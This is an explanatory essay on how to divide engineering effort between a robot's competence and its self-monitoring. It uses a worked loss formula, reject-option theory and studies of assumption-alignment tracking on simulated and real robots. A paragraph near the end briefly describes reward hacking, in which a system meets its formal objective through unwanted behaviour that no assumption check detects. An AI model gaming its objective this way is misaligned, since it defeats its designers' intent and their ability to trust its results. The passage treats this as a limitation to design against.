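# Dividing engineering effort between autonomous behaviour and self-monitoring

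## The design choice and how to calculate it

An autonomous system, such as a warehouse robot, a spacecraft or a learned model, carries out a task without a person steering each step. It will sometimes fail. Its builders can lower the failure rate, and they can also enable the system to detect when it is failing, so that it stops or hands over before the failure does its full damage. Both kinds of work draw on the same engineers and budget.

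*A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits* (Gautam, Whiting and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated robot whose only task is to reach its charger in a maze within a time limit, which ranges from 60 to 300 seconds depending on the maze. The robot can spin on the spot or drive straight ahead. A camera looks down on the maze, and a second sensor registers when the robot is on the charging pad. Three programs control the robot: a mapper that turns each camera image into a map, a planner that finds a path through the map, and a controller that drives the wheels along the path. The planner assumes that nothing in the maze moves except the robot.

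Suppose the engineers have one month to spare. They could improve the planner, so that the robot copes with moving obstacles and reaches the charger more often, or they could write code that detects when the robot is lost. Walls do not move, so if a noisy image makes a wall jump from one map to the next, the map is wrong and a path through it is useless. A robot that detects the jump can stop and call someone instead of driving on until the time runs out.

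Gautam and colleagues argue that designers should work on both, which is sensible but does not settle how to divide the month. In a longer study of the same robot, *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023) treat the division as an open trade-off. They consider it acceptable to put all the effort into behaviour if the robot never fails or if nobody needs to know when it does. Where an unnoticed failure has large consequences, they suggest that a less capable robot with better self-assessment might be the better choice. They illustrate this with hypothetical systems on a sketch without numbers. Calculating the trade-off requires a failure rate, two rates for the monitor and a few prices.

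### Terms

*Competence* is how often a system completes its task to the required standard. Robotics papers call it "proficiency". *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2021) includes the time limit, the range of environments and the standard for the particular context in its definition. For the charger robot, competence is the share of runs it completes within the time limit. *Self-assessment* is a system's estimate, made before, during or after the task, of whether it will meet or has met the standard. An estimate made after a failed run comes too late to prevent that failure, but it may improve the next run.

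A *generator* is a decision-making algorithm that produces behaviour. The robot's three generators are the mapper, the planner and the controller. A *checker* is code that tests one condition while the system runs. An *alignment checker* tests whether an assumption built into a generator currently holds. For example, the mapper identifies the robot by its blue colour and the charger by its red, so it assumes that nothing else in the maze is blue or red. A *progress checker* measures how far and how fast the task is advancing, for example by the robot's average speed. Cao and colleagues use progress checkers as a catch-all because designers overlook some assumptions and can't easily test others.

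The *monitor* is the part of the system that combines one or more checks and raises an alarm or triggers a *fallback*. A fallback is a stop, a handover to a person, or a switch to a simpler controller.

Two rates describe how well a monitor works. The *detection rate* is the share of real failures for which it raises an alarm in time. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound runs in which it raises an alarm. Many monitors produce a score, and the designer picks the threshold at which the score triggers an alarm. A more sensitive threshold raises both rates. Plotting detection rate against false-alarm rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve (AUC) is the monitor's *discriminability*. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 means the monitor separates failures from successes perfectly.

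An AUC is convenient for comparing monitors but not enough for deciding whether to build one. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, point out that an ROC graph separates a detector's performance from how common the failures are and what each error costs. This separation makes the graph useful for describing a detector, but they write that it also makes the graph a poor guide to choosing between detectors unless one is better at every point.

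The calculation should also separate engineering effort from runtime resource use. *Engineering effort* is the one-time work of designing, writing, testing and maintaining a component, measured in hours, money or a proxy such as lines of code. *Runtime resource use* is the computation, time, energy or human attention the component uses each time it operates. A monitor can take little effort to write but use many resources when it runs, or the reverse. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, try to reduce runtime resource use with a fast statistical test that compares what the robot observes with what its model predicted. The robot carries out a full self-assessment only when the test triggers one.

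### Expected loss per task

Every task ends in one of four ways. It fails and the monitor misses it, it fails and the monitor catches it, it would have succeeded but the monitor interrupts it, or it succeeds undisturbed. Give the last outcome a cost of zero. Multiplying each of the others by its probability and adding up gives

Expected loss per task = p[(1 − d)L + dS] + (1 − p)aF

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
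|---|---|---|
| p | probability that a task fails | 0.05, then 0.001 |
| d | detection rate | 0.8 |
| a | false-alarm rate | 0.05 |
| L | cost of an undetected failure | 1,000 |
| S | cost of a detected failure | 100 |
| F | cost of a false alarm | 20 |

This is standard cost-sensitive detection with an added term, S, for the cost of a correctly detected failure. The expected cost in Provost and Fawcett depends on the failure rate, the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the costs of the two errors. It ignores the cost of correct classifications, so a correctly detected failure would cost nothing. But someone still has to fetch the robot, and the task remains undone. When S is zero, the formula is the same as Provost and Fawcett's. Chow (1957), working on machines that read printed characters, had already given separate weights to error, rejection and correct recognition.

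The values in the table are illustrative round numbers, not measurements from a robot. They describe a machine whose unnoticed failures are ten times as bad as its noticed ones and whose false alarms are a nuisance.

| Design | Loss at p = 0.05 | Loss at p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 50 | 1 |
| Failure probability halved, no monitor | 25 | 0.5 |
| Monitor added | 14.95 | 1.28 |
| Both | 7.98 | 1.14 |

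At a failure rate of 5 percent, the robot without a monitor loses an average of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 units a task. Halving the failure rate reduces this to 25 units. Adding the monitor instead reduces the average loss per failure from 1,000 units to 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 100 = 280. Failures then contribute 14 units a task and false alarms add 0.95, for a total of 14.95. Doing both reduces the total to 7.98.

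With one failure in a thousand tasks, the ranking reverses. The robot without a monitor loses only 1 unit per task. The monitor cuts that loss to 0.28 but still interrupts 5 percent of the sound runs, and there are now 999 of those for every failure. The false alarms add almost exactly 1 unit per task, so the total rises to 1.28. The monitor now does harm, even though its code, detection rate and AUC are unchanged.

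### When a monitor starts to pay

A monitor is worth running when the damage it prevents exceeds the nuisance it causes, that is, when pd(L − S) is greater than (1 − p)aF. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the break-even failure rate:

p = aF / [d(L − S) + aF]

With the example's numbers this is 1/721, or about 0.0014. The example's first failure rate, 0.05, is 36 times that value. This margin matters because, as Provost and Fawcett stress, engineers rarely know failure rates and costs precisely. If an engineer estimates p at 0.05 and the true rate is ten times lower, the monitor is still worth running. With an estimate of about 0.002, an error of that size would put the true rate below 0.0014, where the monitor is no longer worth running.

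A stricter test is whether the monitor saves more than the other use of the month, halving the failure rate. Halving the failure rate saves 500p a task, and the monitor saves 721p − 1. The two are equal at a failure rate of about 0.0045. Between 0.0014 and 0.0045, the monitor still gives a net saving, but halving the failure rate saves more.

A monitor that does harm at a low failure rate may still be useful if the designer moves its threshold. The condition for a useful monitor can be rewritten as d/a > (1 − p)F / [p(L − S)]. At p = 0.05 the required ratio is 0.42, which almost any monitor better than guessing can meet. At p = 0.001 it is 22, and the example monitor's ratio is only 0.8/0.05 = 16. Suppose a stricter threshold on the same score caught only half the failures but disturbed one sound run in a thousand. The ratio would be 500, and the loss at p = 0.001 would drop to about 0.57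 units, compared with 1 unit for the robot with no monitor. Whether such a threshold exists depends on the shape of the ROC curve near its lower left corner, and a single AUC figure gives little information about that.

The fallback matters as much as the detector. If stopping the robot prevented little of the loss, so that a detected failure meant a loss of 800 units instead of 100, the example monitor would save about 7 units a task at p = 0.05 instead of 35, even with the same detection code. A month spent on a better way of stopping may therefore be worth more than a month on either the planner or the checks.

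### Chow's reject option

So far the monitor has had fixed rates. The theory of the *reject option* instead gives a rule for deciding, case by case, whether to go ahead. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), the classical source, describes the best rule for a recognition system that may decline to answer and derives a general relation between its error and reject rates. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states in full the version in which a wrong answer carries a loss and abstaining carries a fixed penalty. For each input, the system calculates the expected loss of its best available answer, then answers if that loss is below the penalty and abstains if it is above.

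A two-class example in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets the penalty at 0.2 for refusing and 1 for an error. The system then answers "positive" only if the probability of a positive exceeds 0.8, answers "negative" only if it is below 0.2, and refuses in between. A probability of 0.88 therefore leads to the same decision as 0.96.

For the charger robot, let q be the probability that the present run will fail, given everything the checkers have measured so far. Driving on costs qL on average. Stopping costs qS if the run was going to fail and (1 − q)F if it was not. Stopping is therefore cheaper once

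q > F / (L − S + F)

which is 20/920, or about 2.2 percent. The robot ought to stop while it still has almost a 98 percent chance of success. That looks timid, but an undetected failure costs fifty times as much as a false alarm.

The example's failure rate of 5 percent is above the 2.2 percent threshold, so a robot with no information about the present run should stop and call for a person every time. With d and a both at 1, the formula gives a loss of 24 units a task, less than half of the 50 that the unmonitored robot loses. A project that could really have someone look at every run should therefore compare its monitor with 24. The monitor's information is then worth about 9 units a task, because always stopping would save the rest of the 35 without a detector. At p = 0.001, always stopping would lose 20 units a task and would not be worth considering.

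Franc and colleagues also prove that the classifier that is best without a reject option is still a best choice when the system may refuse. In the ideal case, engineers can therefore build the best generator they can and put a threshold on top, without redesigning the generator to suit the monitor. For any fixed classifier, the best rule for refusing is again a threshold on its expected loss. The theorem doesn't show how much effort to put into each part, and it assumes that the underlying probabilities are known.

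In practice, the probability estimates contain errors. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which Chow's rule performs poorly when those errors are significant. The charger robot would need to tell a 1 percent risk of failure from a 3 percent risk, and learning that difference from experience takes hundreds of comparable runs. However, Franc and colleagues also show that the score does not have to be a correct probability. It only has to rank the cases correctly by risk, because the designer can then choose the threshold separately. An AUC measures this ranking, which is a good reason to report one.

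Sometimes a designer can't measure a crash and ten minutes of an operator's attention in a common unit. Franc and colleagues describe a version of the problem for this case, in which the designer sets an acceptable risk for the cases the system accepts and then maximises the number accepted. The best strategy is still a threshold on expected loss. With the example monitor at p = 0.05, the robot runs about 91 percent of its tasks without an alarm, and 1.1 percent of those tasks fail. With a better planner that halves the failure rate instead, no tasks are interrupted and 2.5 percent fail. A hospital might prefer the monitor and a warehouse the better planner, and neither would have to put a value on a crash.

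### Spreading the engineering cost

The losses above recur with every task, but the month of work is a one-time cost, so dividing that cost by the saving per task gives the number of tasks needed to break even. Suppose the monitor costs 100,000 units to build. At p = 0.05, it saves 50 − 14.95 = 35.05 units per task and breaks even after 2,854 tasks. Halving the failure rate for the same cost saves 25 units per task and breaks even after 4,000. Neither is worthwhile if the robot will perform only 2,000 tasks before its owner scraps it.

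The two improvements need not take equal effort, and in the charger robot the self-assessment took more code to write than the behaviour. Because the monitor saves 35.05 units per task and the improvement in competence saves 25, the monitor could take 140,200 units to build and still break even as quickly as the 100,000-unit improvement in competence. If it would take more than that, improving the planner first is the better choice when the aim is to break even sooner. At p = 0.001, halving the failure rate takes 200,000 tasks to break even, and the monitor as tuned never does.

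The resources used to run the monitor enter the formula as an amount subtracted for every task, whether or not the task fails. Subtracting one unit per task for computation would barely matter at p = 0.05, where the saving would drop from 35.05 to 34.05, but it would double the break-even failure rate from about 0.0014 to 0.0028. The rarer the failures, the more it matters that a monitor uses few resources, which favours a design like that of Conlon and colleagues.

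Work on self-monitoring does not always compete with work on autonomous behaviour for budget, although the discussion so far assumes it does. In *iAm.md* (2026), a software agent wrote the code for a robot skill, with or without a document that describes the robot and supports self-assessment. With the document, the agent reached a verified result in 50 minutes, using 8.5 million input tokens. Without it, the agent had used 20.3 million input tokens when it reached the 110-minute limit, and the skill still did not work. Checks developed from failed attempts stayed in the code and guided later revisions. The robot succeeded in four of ten grasp attempts with the document and none of nineteen without it. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that self-assessment reduced the engineering effort needed to produce a working skill in this case.

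### What one more improvement is worth

There is usually a second month of engineering effort to allocate after the first. By then, the choice depends on the benefit of a small further gain, which the formula gives separately for each quantity.

Raising the detection rate d saves p(L − S) per task for each unit of increase in d. At p = 0.05 that is 45, so an increase of ten percentage points saves 4.5 units a task, whatever the current detection rate. The saving is proportional to the failure rate p, so at p = 0.001 the same increase saves 0.09 units a task.

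Improving competence saves L − d(L − S) − aF per task for each unit it reduces p. This saving shrinks as the monitor catches more failures. With no monitor, it equals L, and reducing the failure rate by one percentage point saves 10 units per task. With the example monitor, it equals 279, so the same reduction saves only 2.79 units. At a detection rate of 0.95, the reduction would save 1.44 units.

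Reducing the false-alarm rate a saves (1 − p)F per unit of reduction. At p = 0.05, halving the example monitor's false-alarm rate saves about half a unit per task, which is hardly worth a month of engineering. At p = 0.001 it still saves about half a unit, but that is now more than perfect detection (0.18) or halving the failure rate (0.14) would save. For a robot that seldom fails, the next month of engineering should therefore go to reducing false alarms.

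Competence and detection are thus substitutes, and each reduces the value of adding the other. Halving the failure rate saves 25 units a task on the bare robot but only 6.98 on a robot that already has the monitor, so its payback period rises from 4,000 tasks to 14,337. The monitor loses less of its value when added second. It saves 35.05 units a task on the bare robot and 17.03 once the failure rate has been halved, when its payback period is 5,874 tasks. Adding the savings from two separate business cases, each starting from the bare robot, would give 60 units a task, although the bare robot loses only 50.

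### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats d and p as independent, but a better planner may mainly remove failures that were easy to detect, which would lower the detection rate.

It also assumes that d, the measured detection rate, will hold in real use. Engineers measure d on failures that somebody thought to provoke. In the charger mazes, the researchers added camera noise and distortion, changed the robot's speed and made its wheels pull to one side. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) observes that capturing and validating all the assumptions implicit in an algorithm's design is generally hard. Gautam and colleagues, for example, had no checker for the charger robot's assumption that its camera is mounted in the right place and points straight down, because one was too difficult to write. If a quarter of the failures in real use come from causes that no checker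 covers, the detection rate falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and the loss at p = 0.05 rises from 14.95 to 23.95. That removes nearly all of the monitor's advantage over halving the failure rate, which gives a loss of 25.

The last omission is the person who receives the alarm. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) calculated how often alarms would be correct in software that looks for break-ins on a computer network. His hypothetical installation writes a million log records a day, of which 20 belong to an intrusion. If a detector catches all 20 and raises a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are correct. With one false alarm per thousand harmless records, about 2 percent are correct. Axelsson believed that a security officer would soon learn to ignore such a system. He had no experiment on security staff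 and relied on studies of plant control rooms, which seemed to indicate that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

The example monitor is already past that mark. Its alarms are genuine 46 percent of the time at p = 0.05 and less than 2 percent of the time at p = 0.001. If the staff come to act on only half of all alarms, true or false, the saving at p = 0.05 halves to 17.5 units a task and the payback doubles to 5,707 tasks. Better competence lowers the genuine share further, because it removes true alarms and leaves the false ones. Halving the failure rate to 0.025 lowers the share to 29 percent. To keep it at 46 percent, the engineers would also have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to about 2.4 percent.

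## Three robots that track their own assumptions

The charger robot's stopping rule depends on q, the probability that the current run will fail. *Assumption-alignment tracking* is a way to estimate q. Gautam and colleagues developed it on the charger robot, and Cao and colleagues extended it to a second simulated robot and a real robot arm. Both papers start from the idea that a decision-making algorithm works as intended while its designers' assumptions hold, and becomes less predictable when they don't. Violated assumptions should therefore give early evidence that a run will fail.

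### From checks to a success probability

The designers first list what each generator assumes. Some assumptions are about its inputs, which include the sensors, motors and surroundings. The charger robot's mapper assumes that the camera images are recent and have little noise, and the controller assumes that the robot moves straight when it drives forward. Other assumptions are about outputs, for example that the length of the planned path stays consistent from one plan to the next. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that listing these assumptions takes a deep understanding of the system, which a team that assembles a robot from off-the-shelf algorithms may not have.

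The designers then write an alignment checker for each assumption they can test. In the first version of the method, every checker returned true or false at each time step. In the later version, a checker can also return a number. For the charger robot, two progress checkers measure its average speed and the share of the original distance it has covered.

One bad image can trigger a checker in a perfectly good run, so the robot smooths the alignment readings. If v is a checker's present reading, its smoothed value f is

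f(now) = 0.3 × f(previous step) + 0.7 × v

When a reading changes from 0 to 1 and stays there, the smoothed value rises to 0.7, 0.91 and 0.97 over three steps. If the reading returns to 0 after one step, the smoothed value falls from 0.7 to 0.21 and then 0.06. Cao and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9 on the old value in one of their studies and found that the choice made little difference. They did not smooth the progress readings, which already summarise the run so far. The smoothed alignment readings and the progress readings form a *feature vector*, a list of numbers that describes the robot's situation at one moment.

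The robot searches its stored feature vectors from earlier runs for those nearest to the present vector. Gautam and colleagues used the 15 nearest. The robot calculates the distance between two vectors by multiplying the absolute difference in each entry by a fixed weight and adding the results. For the charger robot, the researchers gave each alignment checker a weight of 1, average speed a weight of 2 and distance covered a weight of 3. They chose these weights by judgement and did not try to optimise them.

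Each stored vector has a *scaling coefficient*, which is the time the robot actually took to finish from that moment divided by the time it should have taken if every assumption had held. A coefficient of 2 means the rest of the run took twice as long as planned. For the charger robot, the planned time is four seconds to turn onto each segment of the path, plus 1.2 times the driving time at full speed. A path with seven segments and 60 seconds of driving at full speed would have a planned time of 28 + 72 = 100 seconds.

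Each neighbour then gives one prediction for the present run:

Estimated finishing time = elapsed time + predicted remaining time × scaling coefficient

In the first version, the coefficient also multiplied the elapsed time, even though that time is known exactly. Nearer neighbours have larger weights, and the weights of all the neighbours add up to 1. The success probability is the total weight of the neighbours whose estimated finishing time is within the limit.

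These numbers are illustrative, not data from the studies. The robot has been driving for 60 seconds, the planned remaining time is 100 seconds and the limit is 220 seconds. The example uses four neighbours to keep the arithmetic short.

| Scaling coefficient | Weight | Estimated finishing time | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 160 s | Yes |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 180 s | Yes |
| 2.0 | 0.2 | 260 s | No |
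| 2.5 | 0.1 | 310 s | No |

The success probability is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The weighted average finishing time is 201 seconds, which is within the limit, so estimating only the average would miss the 30 percent risk of failure. At the prices in the earlier example, stopping was cheaper once the risk exceeded 2.2 percent, so this robot should stop.

The example also suggests how coarse the estimate is. With 15 equally weighted neighbours, one late neighbour adds 6.7 percentage points to the estimated risk, so a single stored moment can move the estimate from zero to well past the 2.2 percent threshold.

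The prediction slowly gets worse as time passes, even if no checker has registered anything new. Suppose the robot spends another 60 seconds without making progress, so that the planned remaining time is still 100 seconds. The same four neighbours now give 220, 240, 320 and 370 seconds, and the success probability drops to 0.4.

### How the researchers tested it

| | Charger robot (simulated) | Discrete maze (simulated) | Sawyer arm (real) |
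|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Drive to the charger | Reach a goal cell in a grid | Arrange nine blocks on a table |
| Standard | 60 to 300 s, depending on the maze | Limits on moves and on wall collisions | 300 s |
| Training | 41 runs in each of two mazes | 50 runs per assumed world, one difference at most | 30 runs |
| Testing | 41 runs in each of two other mazes | 50 runs per assumed world, two differences | 30 runs |

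For the charger robot, the researchers paired camera noise or distortion with a changed speed or a pull to one side, and varied the strength of each. They tested the predictor in new mazes, but with kinds of fault it had already encountered.

The robot in the discrete maze moves one cell at a time, and a move sometimes takes it in the wrong direction. Its sensors are right 99 percent of the time. It plans its route for an assumed world, which may differ from the actual one in the position of the walls, the available moves, the reliability of a move or the rewards. The researchers used three actual worlds. For each, they trained the predictor on one assumed world that matched the actual one and ten that differed from it in one respect. They then tested the predictor on ten that differed in two respects, to see whether experience with single errors carries over to combined ones. In total, there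 were 1,650 training runs and 1,500 test runs.

The Sawyer is a jointed arm with a gripper, and it views the table through a ceiling camera. It takes about nine seconds to pick up a block and put it down elsewhere. The researchers did 10 of the 30 training runs under normal conditions. In the other 20, they altered the camera's colour, exposure or brightness, which often made the arm overlook blocks or mistake one for another. They split the 30 test runs the same way. That is a small test set, and all its deliberate faults were in the camera.

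### Which checks predict failure, and when

The charger robot took longer to finish a maze when its checkers detected more violations per unit of time. The correlation with completion time ranged from 0.778 in the first maze to 0.890 in the fourth. Cao and colleagues checked this relationship only for the charger robot. They had also provoked faults for which they had written checkers, so a strong correlation is less surprising than it would be for faults that arose in ordinary use.

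The predictor separated successes from failures well in all three systems by halfway through the time limit. It separated them much earlier for the charger robot and the arm, whose overhead cameras show the whole workspace. A bad image or a missing block can violate an assumption before the robot moves. The robot in the discrete maze senses only its own cell and the cells next to it, so it has to travel before it can detect that its assumptions are wrong.

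The researchers also ran the predictor with only the alignment checkers and with only the progress checkers. Both versions eventually reached a high AUC, but the one with alignment checkers did so sooner. The gap was widest in the first half of the charger robot's and the arm's runs. This makes sense because a noisy image violates an assumption immediately, while average speed changes only after the noise has slowed the robot down.

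That head start is more useful when damage happens slowly. If the charger robot's only loss is wasted time, an alarm halfway through saves about half of it, and two progress checkers may be enough. If a robot could break something in its first minute, a warning in the third minute would come too late to prevent the damage. The same progress checker could therefore have a high detection rate on the charger robot and a rate close to zero on the other. Engineers also can't take the loss formula's failure rate from these results, because the failure rate in the experiments depended on how many faults the researchers introduced and how severe they were.

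### When conditions change during a run

Cao and colleagues also made six runs in which conditions changed partway through. Three used the charger robot, one used the discrete maze and two used the arm. These runs can show how a predictor goes wrong, but there are too few of them to show how often.

The alignment checkers did well when the new conditions resembled the training data. When camera noise began after 60 seconds, the charger robot's alignment-only prediction dropped immediately. The progress-only prediction stayed high for a long time because the robot had started well, and the combined prediction fell at an intermediate speed. In the reverse case, the noise stopped after 60 seconds and the robot reached the charger. The alignment-only and combined predictions recovered almost at once, while the progress-only prediction again lagged. With the arm, the researchers changed the camera's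 colour and brightness after 54 seconds. All three predictions fell quickly, and the arm failed to finish.

Wheel damage gave a much worse result. After 60 seconds of normal operation, the researchers biased the charger robot's wheels so strongly that it drove in circles when it tried to go straight. The article's text gives the bias as -4.5 and a figure caption gives -4.0, both far outside the training range of -2 to 2. The alignment checkers detected the violations, yet the robot still predicted that it would finish in time. All three predictions started to fall only after a substantial delay. The nearest stored vectors probably came from runs with a milder pull to one side, in which the robot still got to the charger. The robot needed either past runs with severe damage or some way to recognise that it had none, rather than more alignment checkers.

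In the discrete maze, the researchers added walls near the robot at move 15. A checker that compares the neighbouring cells with the assumed map detected the change one move later, and the alignment-only prediction fell. It rose again after two more moves because the robot was still getting closer to the goal, which outweighed the unexpected walls. From move 29 the robot kept running into a wall. No alignment checker tested the assumption that the robot would avoid collisions. The one for collisions tested whether the sensor reported them correctly. The alignment-only prediction responded at move 36, whereas a progress checker that counted collisions lowered the progress-only prediction soon after they began. The combined predictor was the best of the three because it responded to both the new walls and the collisions.

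In the last run, a person spent 60 seconds moving each block away just before the arm could grasp it, which had not happened in any training run. The planner assumes that nothing moves except the arm and the block it is carrying. A checker existed to detect violations of this assumption, but it did not work as specified, so the alignment-only predictor kept predicting success. The progress checkers detected the repeated attempts, and within 30 to 40 seconds both the progress-only and the combined predictors gave a high probability of failure, without needing to identify the cause.

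Cao and colleagues therefore recommend using both kinds of checker. They suggest that a system may need only a few progress checkers, because each one reflects the work of several generators. This is a good argument for writing progress checkers first when time is short. However, these checkers give late warnings and little information about what went wrong, so whoever receives the alarm has to find the fault.

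The trick also shows that a correct warning can count as a false alarm. When the person stopped moving the blocks, the arm finished the task in less than 100 seconds, well within its limit. Stopping at 40 seconds would have interrupted a run that was going to succeed, although the researchers note that the arm could not have succeeded had the trick continued. A fallback that pauses and tries again later would suit such a case better than one that ends the run. The combined predictor could support this because its prediction recovered faster than the progress-only predictor's.

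### How much failure data the method needs

The scaling coefficients are informative only if some of the past runs went wrong. Such runs take little more than computing time in a simulator, but they are costly and risky on a real robot. *Proficiency Self-Assessment without Breaking the Robot* (Cao, Crandall and colleagues, 2023) tested whether data from normal runs alone are enough to detect trouble. The team used the same checkers to train *one-class classifiers*, which learn the region that normal feature vectors occupy. A new vector's anomaly score is its distance from that region.

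Four such algorithms separated normal from abnormal conditions with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.97 for the charger robot and 0.89 to 0.93 for the arm. When the researchers added camera noise to a normal run, the anomaly score rose sharply. The AUC figures may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried a range of settings for each algorithm and reported only the best result. They could calculate the AUC only because they had abnormal data. A team without any would have to choose the settings without knowing how well each one detected abnormal conditions. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, later studied the same question for robots that learn by imitation.

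An abnormal condition also doesn't always lead to failure. The charger robot needed an average of 96 seconds under normal conditions and 105 seconds with a changed wheel speed. It needed 254 seconds with camera noise, and 300 seconds with noise and a pull to one side. A monitor that stopped the robot for every anomaly would probably interrupt many runs with a changed wheel speed that would have succeeded. An AUC of 0.96 for recognising abnormal conditions therefore doesn't measure how well the monitor predicts failure.

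The robot still needs some experience of things going wrong, though perhaps very little, to judge how serious an anomaly is. The researchers picked one stored vector at random from each of three abnormal conditions and tracked its distance from the robot's current vector during a run where camera noise began partway through. The distance to the two vectors from noisy runs tended to shrink when the noise started, while the distance to the vector from a run with a changed speed did not. The researchers call the result preliminary, but if it holds up, a handful of bad runs could be enough to identify the type of fault and look up how much delay it usually causes.

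A team can therefore build an anomaly alarm from normal runs and postpone the expensive runs. The alarm would probably have gone off for the damaged wheels, since the checkers detected the violations, but the paper's tests of mid-run changes covered only camera faults.

Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, trained a second model to predict whether a first model's prediction is correct. The second model's four inputs are the first model's probability, the share of the estimated total time that has passed, the share of the task the robot has completed, and the average distance to the nearest stored vectors, which should be large when the robot has no comparable experience. It separated right predictions from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.939 for the charger robot and 0.948 for the arm. The training and test data came from the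 same collection of runs, so these figures don't show how well the model would work with damage beyond anything in its training.

The second model also needs additional runs with known outcomes, including failures. When the researchers used those runs to train the original predictor instead, its AUC for predicting success rose from 0.916 to 0.985 for the charger robot and from 0.774 to 0.886 for the arm. The two models predict different things, so their scores are not directly comparable, but a team with few failed runs would have to decide which model to train on them.

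The same paper measured *calibration*, how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. The original predictor's probabilities were off by an average of 9.2 percentage points for the charger robot and 24.4 for the arm. A robot with errors that large can't apply a 2.2 percent stopping threshold directly. A standard correction, which fits a two-parameter curve to additional runs, reduced the errors to 0.7 and 1.8 points and left the AUC almost unchanged. If the additional runs are available, this is probably one of the easiest improvements a team can make to a monitor that already ranks runs well.

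*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* points out that even with good data, an algorithm can find a loophole that defeats its designers' intentions without violating any of their assumptions. One example is *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well on its formal objective by doing something nobody wanted. No alignment checker would detect that. As a complement, the paper proposes that the system evaluate the model behind its decisions as a whole against the required standard, so that designers don't have to list and test every assumption. It also warns that the checks for a sophisticated algorithm could together use more computation than the algorithm itself.

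## Code for behaviour and code for checks in the same robot

Cao and colleagues wrote about 1,100 lines of code to make the charger robot drive and more than 2,700 lines, roughly 70 percent of the total, to make it assess itself. The driving code consists of the mapper, planner and controller. The self-assessment code consists of the checkers and the function that turns their readings into a prediction of success. The team counted lines only for this robot, but found that self-assessment took more effort than behaviour in its other systems as well.

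The ratio is a reason to ask whether fewer checks would have been enough and whether the effort saved would have done more good in the planner, but it doesn't show by itself that the team wrote too many.

### Three ways to divide the effort

Cao and colleagues sketch three hypothetical robots. System A, with all the effort in behaviour, suits a robot that never fails or whose failures nobody needs to identify. System B, with more of the effort in self-assessment, suits cases where unidentified failures have large consequences. System C falls between the two, with reasonable but not ideal behaviour and self-assessment, and Cao and colleagues do not say when it would be the right choice.

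By the loss formula, a monitor prevents a loss of pd(L − S) per task, so it prevents nothing if either condition for System A holds, meaning that the failure rate p is zero or that an undetected failure causes no more loss than a detected one. With the loss values from the earlier example, System A loses 25 units a task if it fails in 2.5 percent of its tasks. System B, which has the example monitor, loses 1 + 279p units a task, so it could fail in 8.6 percent of its tasks, more than three times as often as System A, and still lose no more. But if System A failed only once in a thousand tasks, System B could match it only by never failing, because false alarms alone lose System B about 1 unit a task.

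Splitting the effort evenly can be little better than spending it all on behaviour. Suppose the engineers split their month in half, and each half achieves half of what a full month would. The failure rate drops from 5 to 3.75 percent, and the monitor detects 40 percent of failures instead of 80, with the same false-alarm rate. The loss is then 24.96 units a task, compared with 25 after a month spent entirely on behaviour and 14.95 after a month spent entirely on the monitor.

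System C, which splits the month, is the best choice only if the returns from additional checks diminish quickly. In this example, the monitor would have to detect about 70 percent of failures after half a month of work.

### How many checks the robot needs

Cao and colleagues had already written a full set of alignment checkers for the charger robot, so they could examine those returns by leaving some out. They grouped the checkers by what each one tests, such as the sensors, the actuators (here the wheels) or the generators' outputs. Then they ran the predictor with different subsets and measured how well it separated successes from failures early in a run.

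They measured the effort behind each subset by the number of checkers and by the lines of code. They excluded the two progress checkers from this count because those had taken minimal effort to write.

From the start, every subset did much better than guessing, though the subset of output checkers and the subset of actuator checkers initially did worse than the others. Once 10 percent of the mission time had passed, all the subsets had high AUCs that differed only slightly. The time limits in the two test mazes were 300 and 220 seconds, so the weaker subsets needed no more than 30 and 22 seconds to catch up. That delay hardly matters for a robot whose failures only waste time.

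The team then compared each subset's AUC after 5 percent of the mission with the share of the checkers it used. The sensor checkers had a high AUC for relatively little effort, but timing probably explains much of their advantage. Camera noise is detectable before the robot moves, while a wheel that pulls to one side can't be detected until the robot drives. Some output checkers compare one map or path with the next, so they need at least two.

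These results suggest that the first few checkers achieve most of what the full set does, which is what System C needs. Before putting a subset into the loss formula, a team would still have to measure the subset's detection rate at the false-alarm rate the team can tolerate.

### Overlapping checks

A few checkers can do nearly as well as all of them because many react to the same fault. Cao and colleagues noticed that when the charger robot's sensors and wheels had problems, its generators' outputs tended to violate the assumptions made about them, probably as a result. For example, a noisy image can produce an inconsistent map. Camera noise also often triggered the wheel checkers, even when the wheels were fine. They call these observations anecdotal and report no measured correlations between checkers.

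If two checkers nearly always react together, the robot can predict failure with only one of them, but it may lose information about the cause. For example, if a team kept only the actuator checkers, camera noise could still trigger an alarm, and a technician who trusted it would inspect the wheels instead of the camera.

Overlap can also be a reason to write an additional checker. On the Sawyer arm, one checker tests whether the image has the expected brightness, and another tests whether the table looks as expected. Making these two robust would have taken considerable effort. Two others, which test whether the blocks are visible and whether any are missing, were easier to write and more reliable.

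In one run, the lighting unintentionally changed slightly after 20 seconds. The brightness and table checkers registered violations, but the two block checkers did not. The robot continued to predict success and finished in just under a minute. A monitor that stopped the arm whenever the brightness checker registered a violation would have interrupted a good run.

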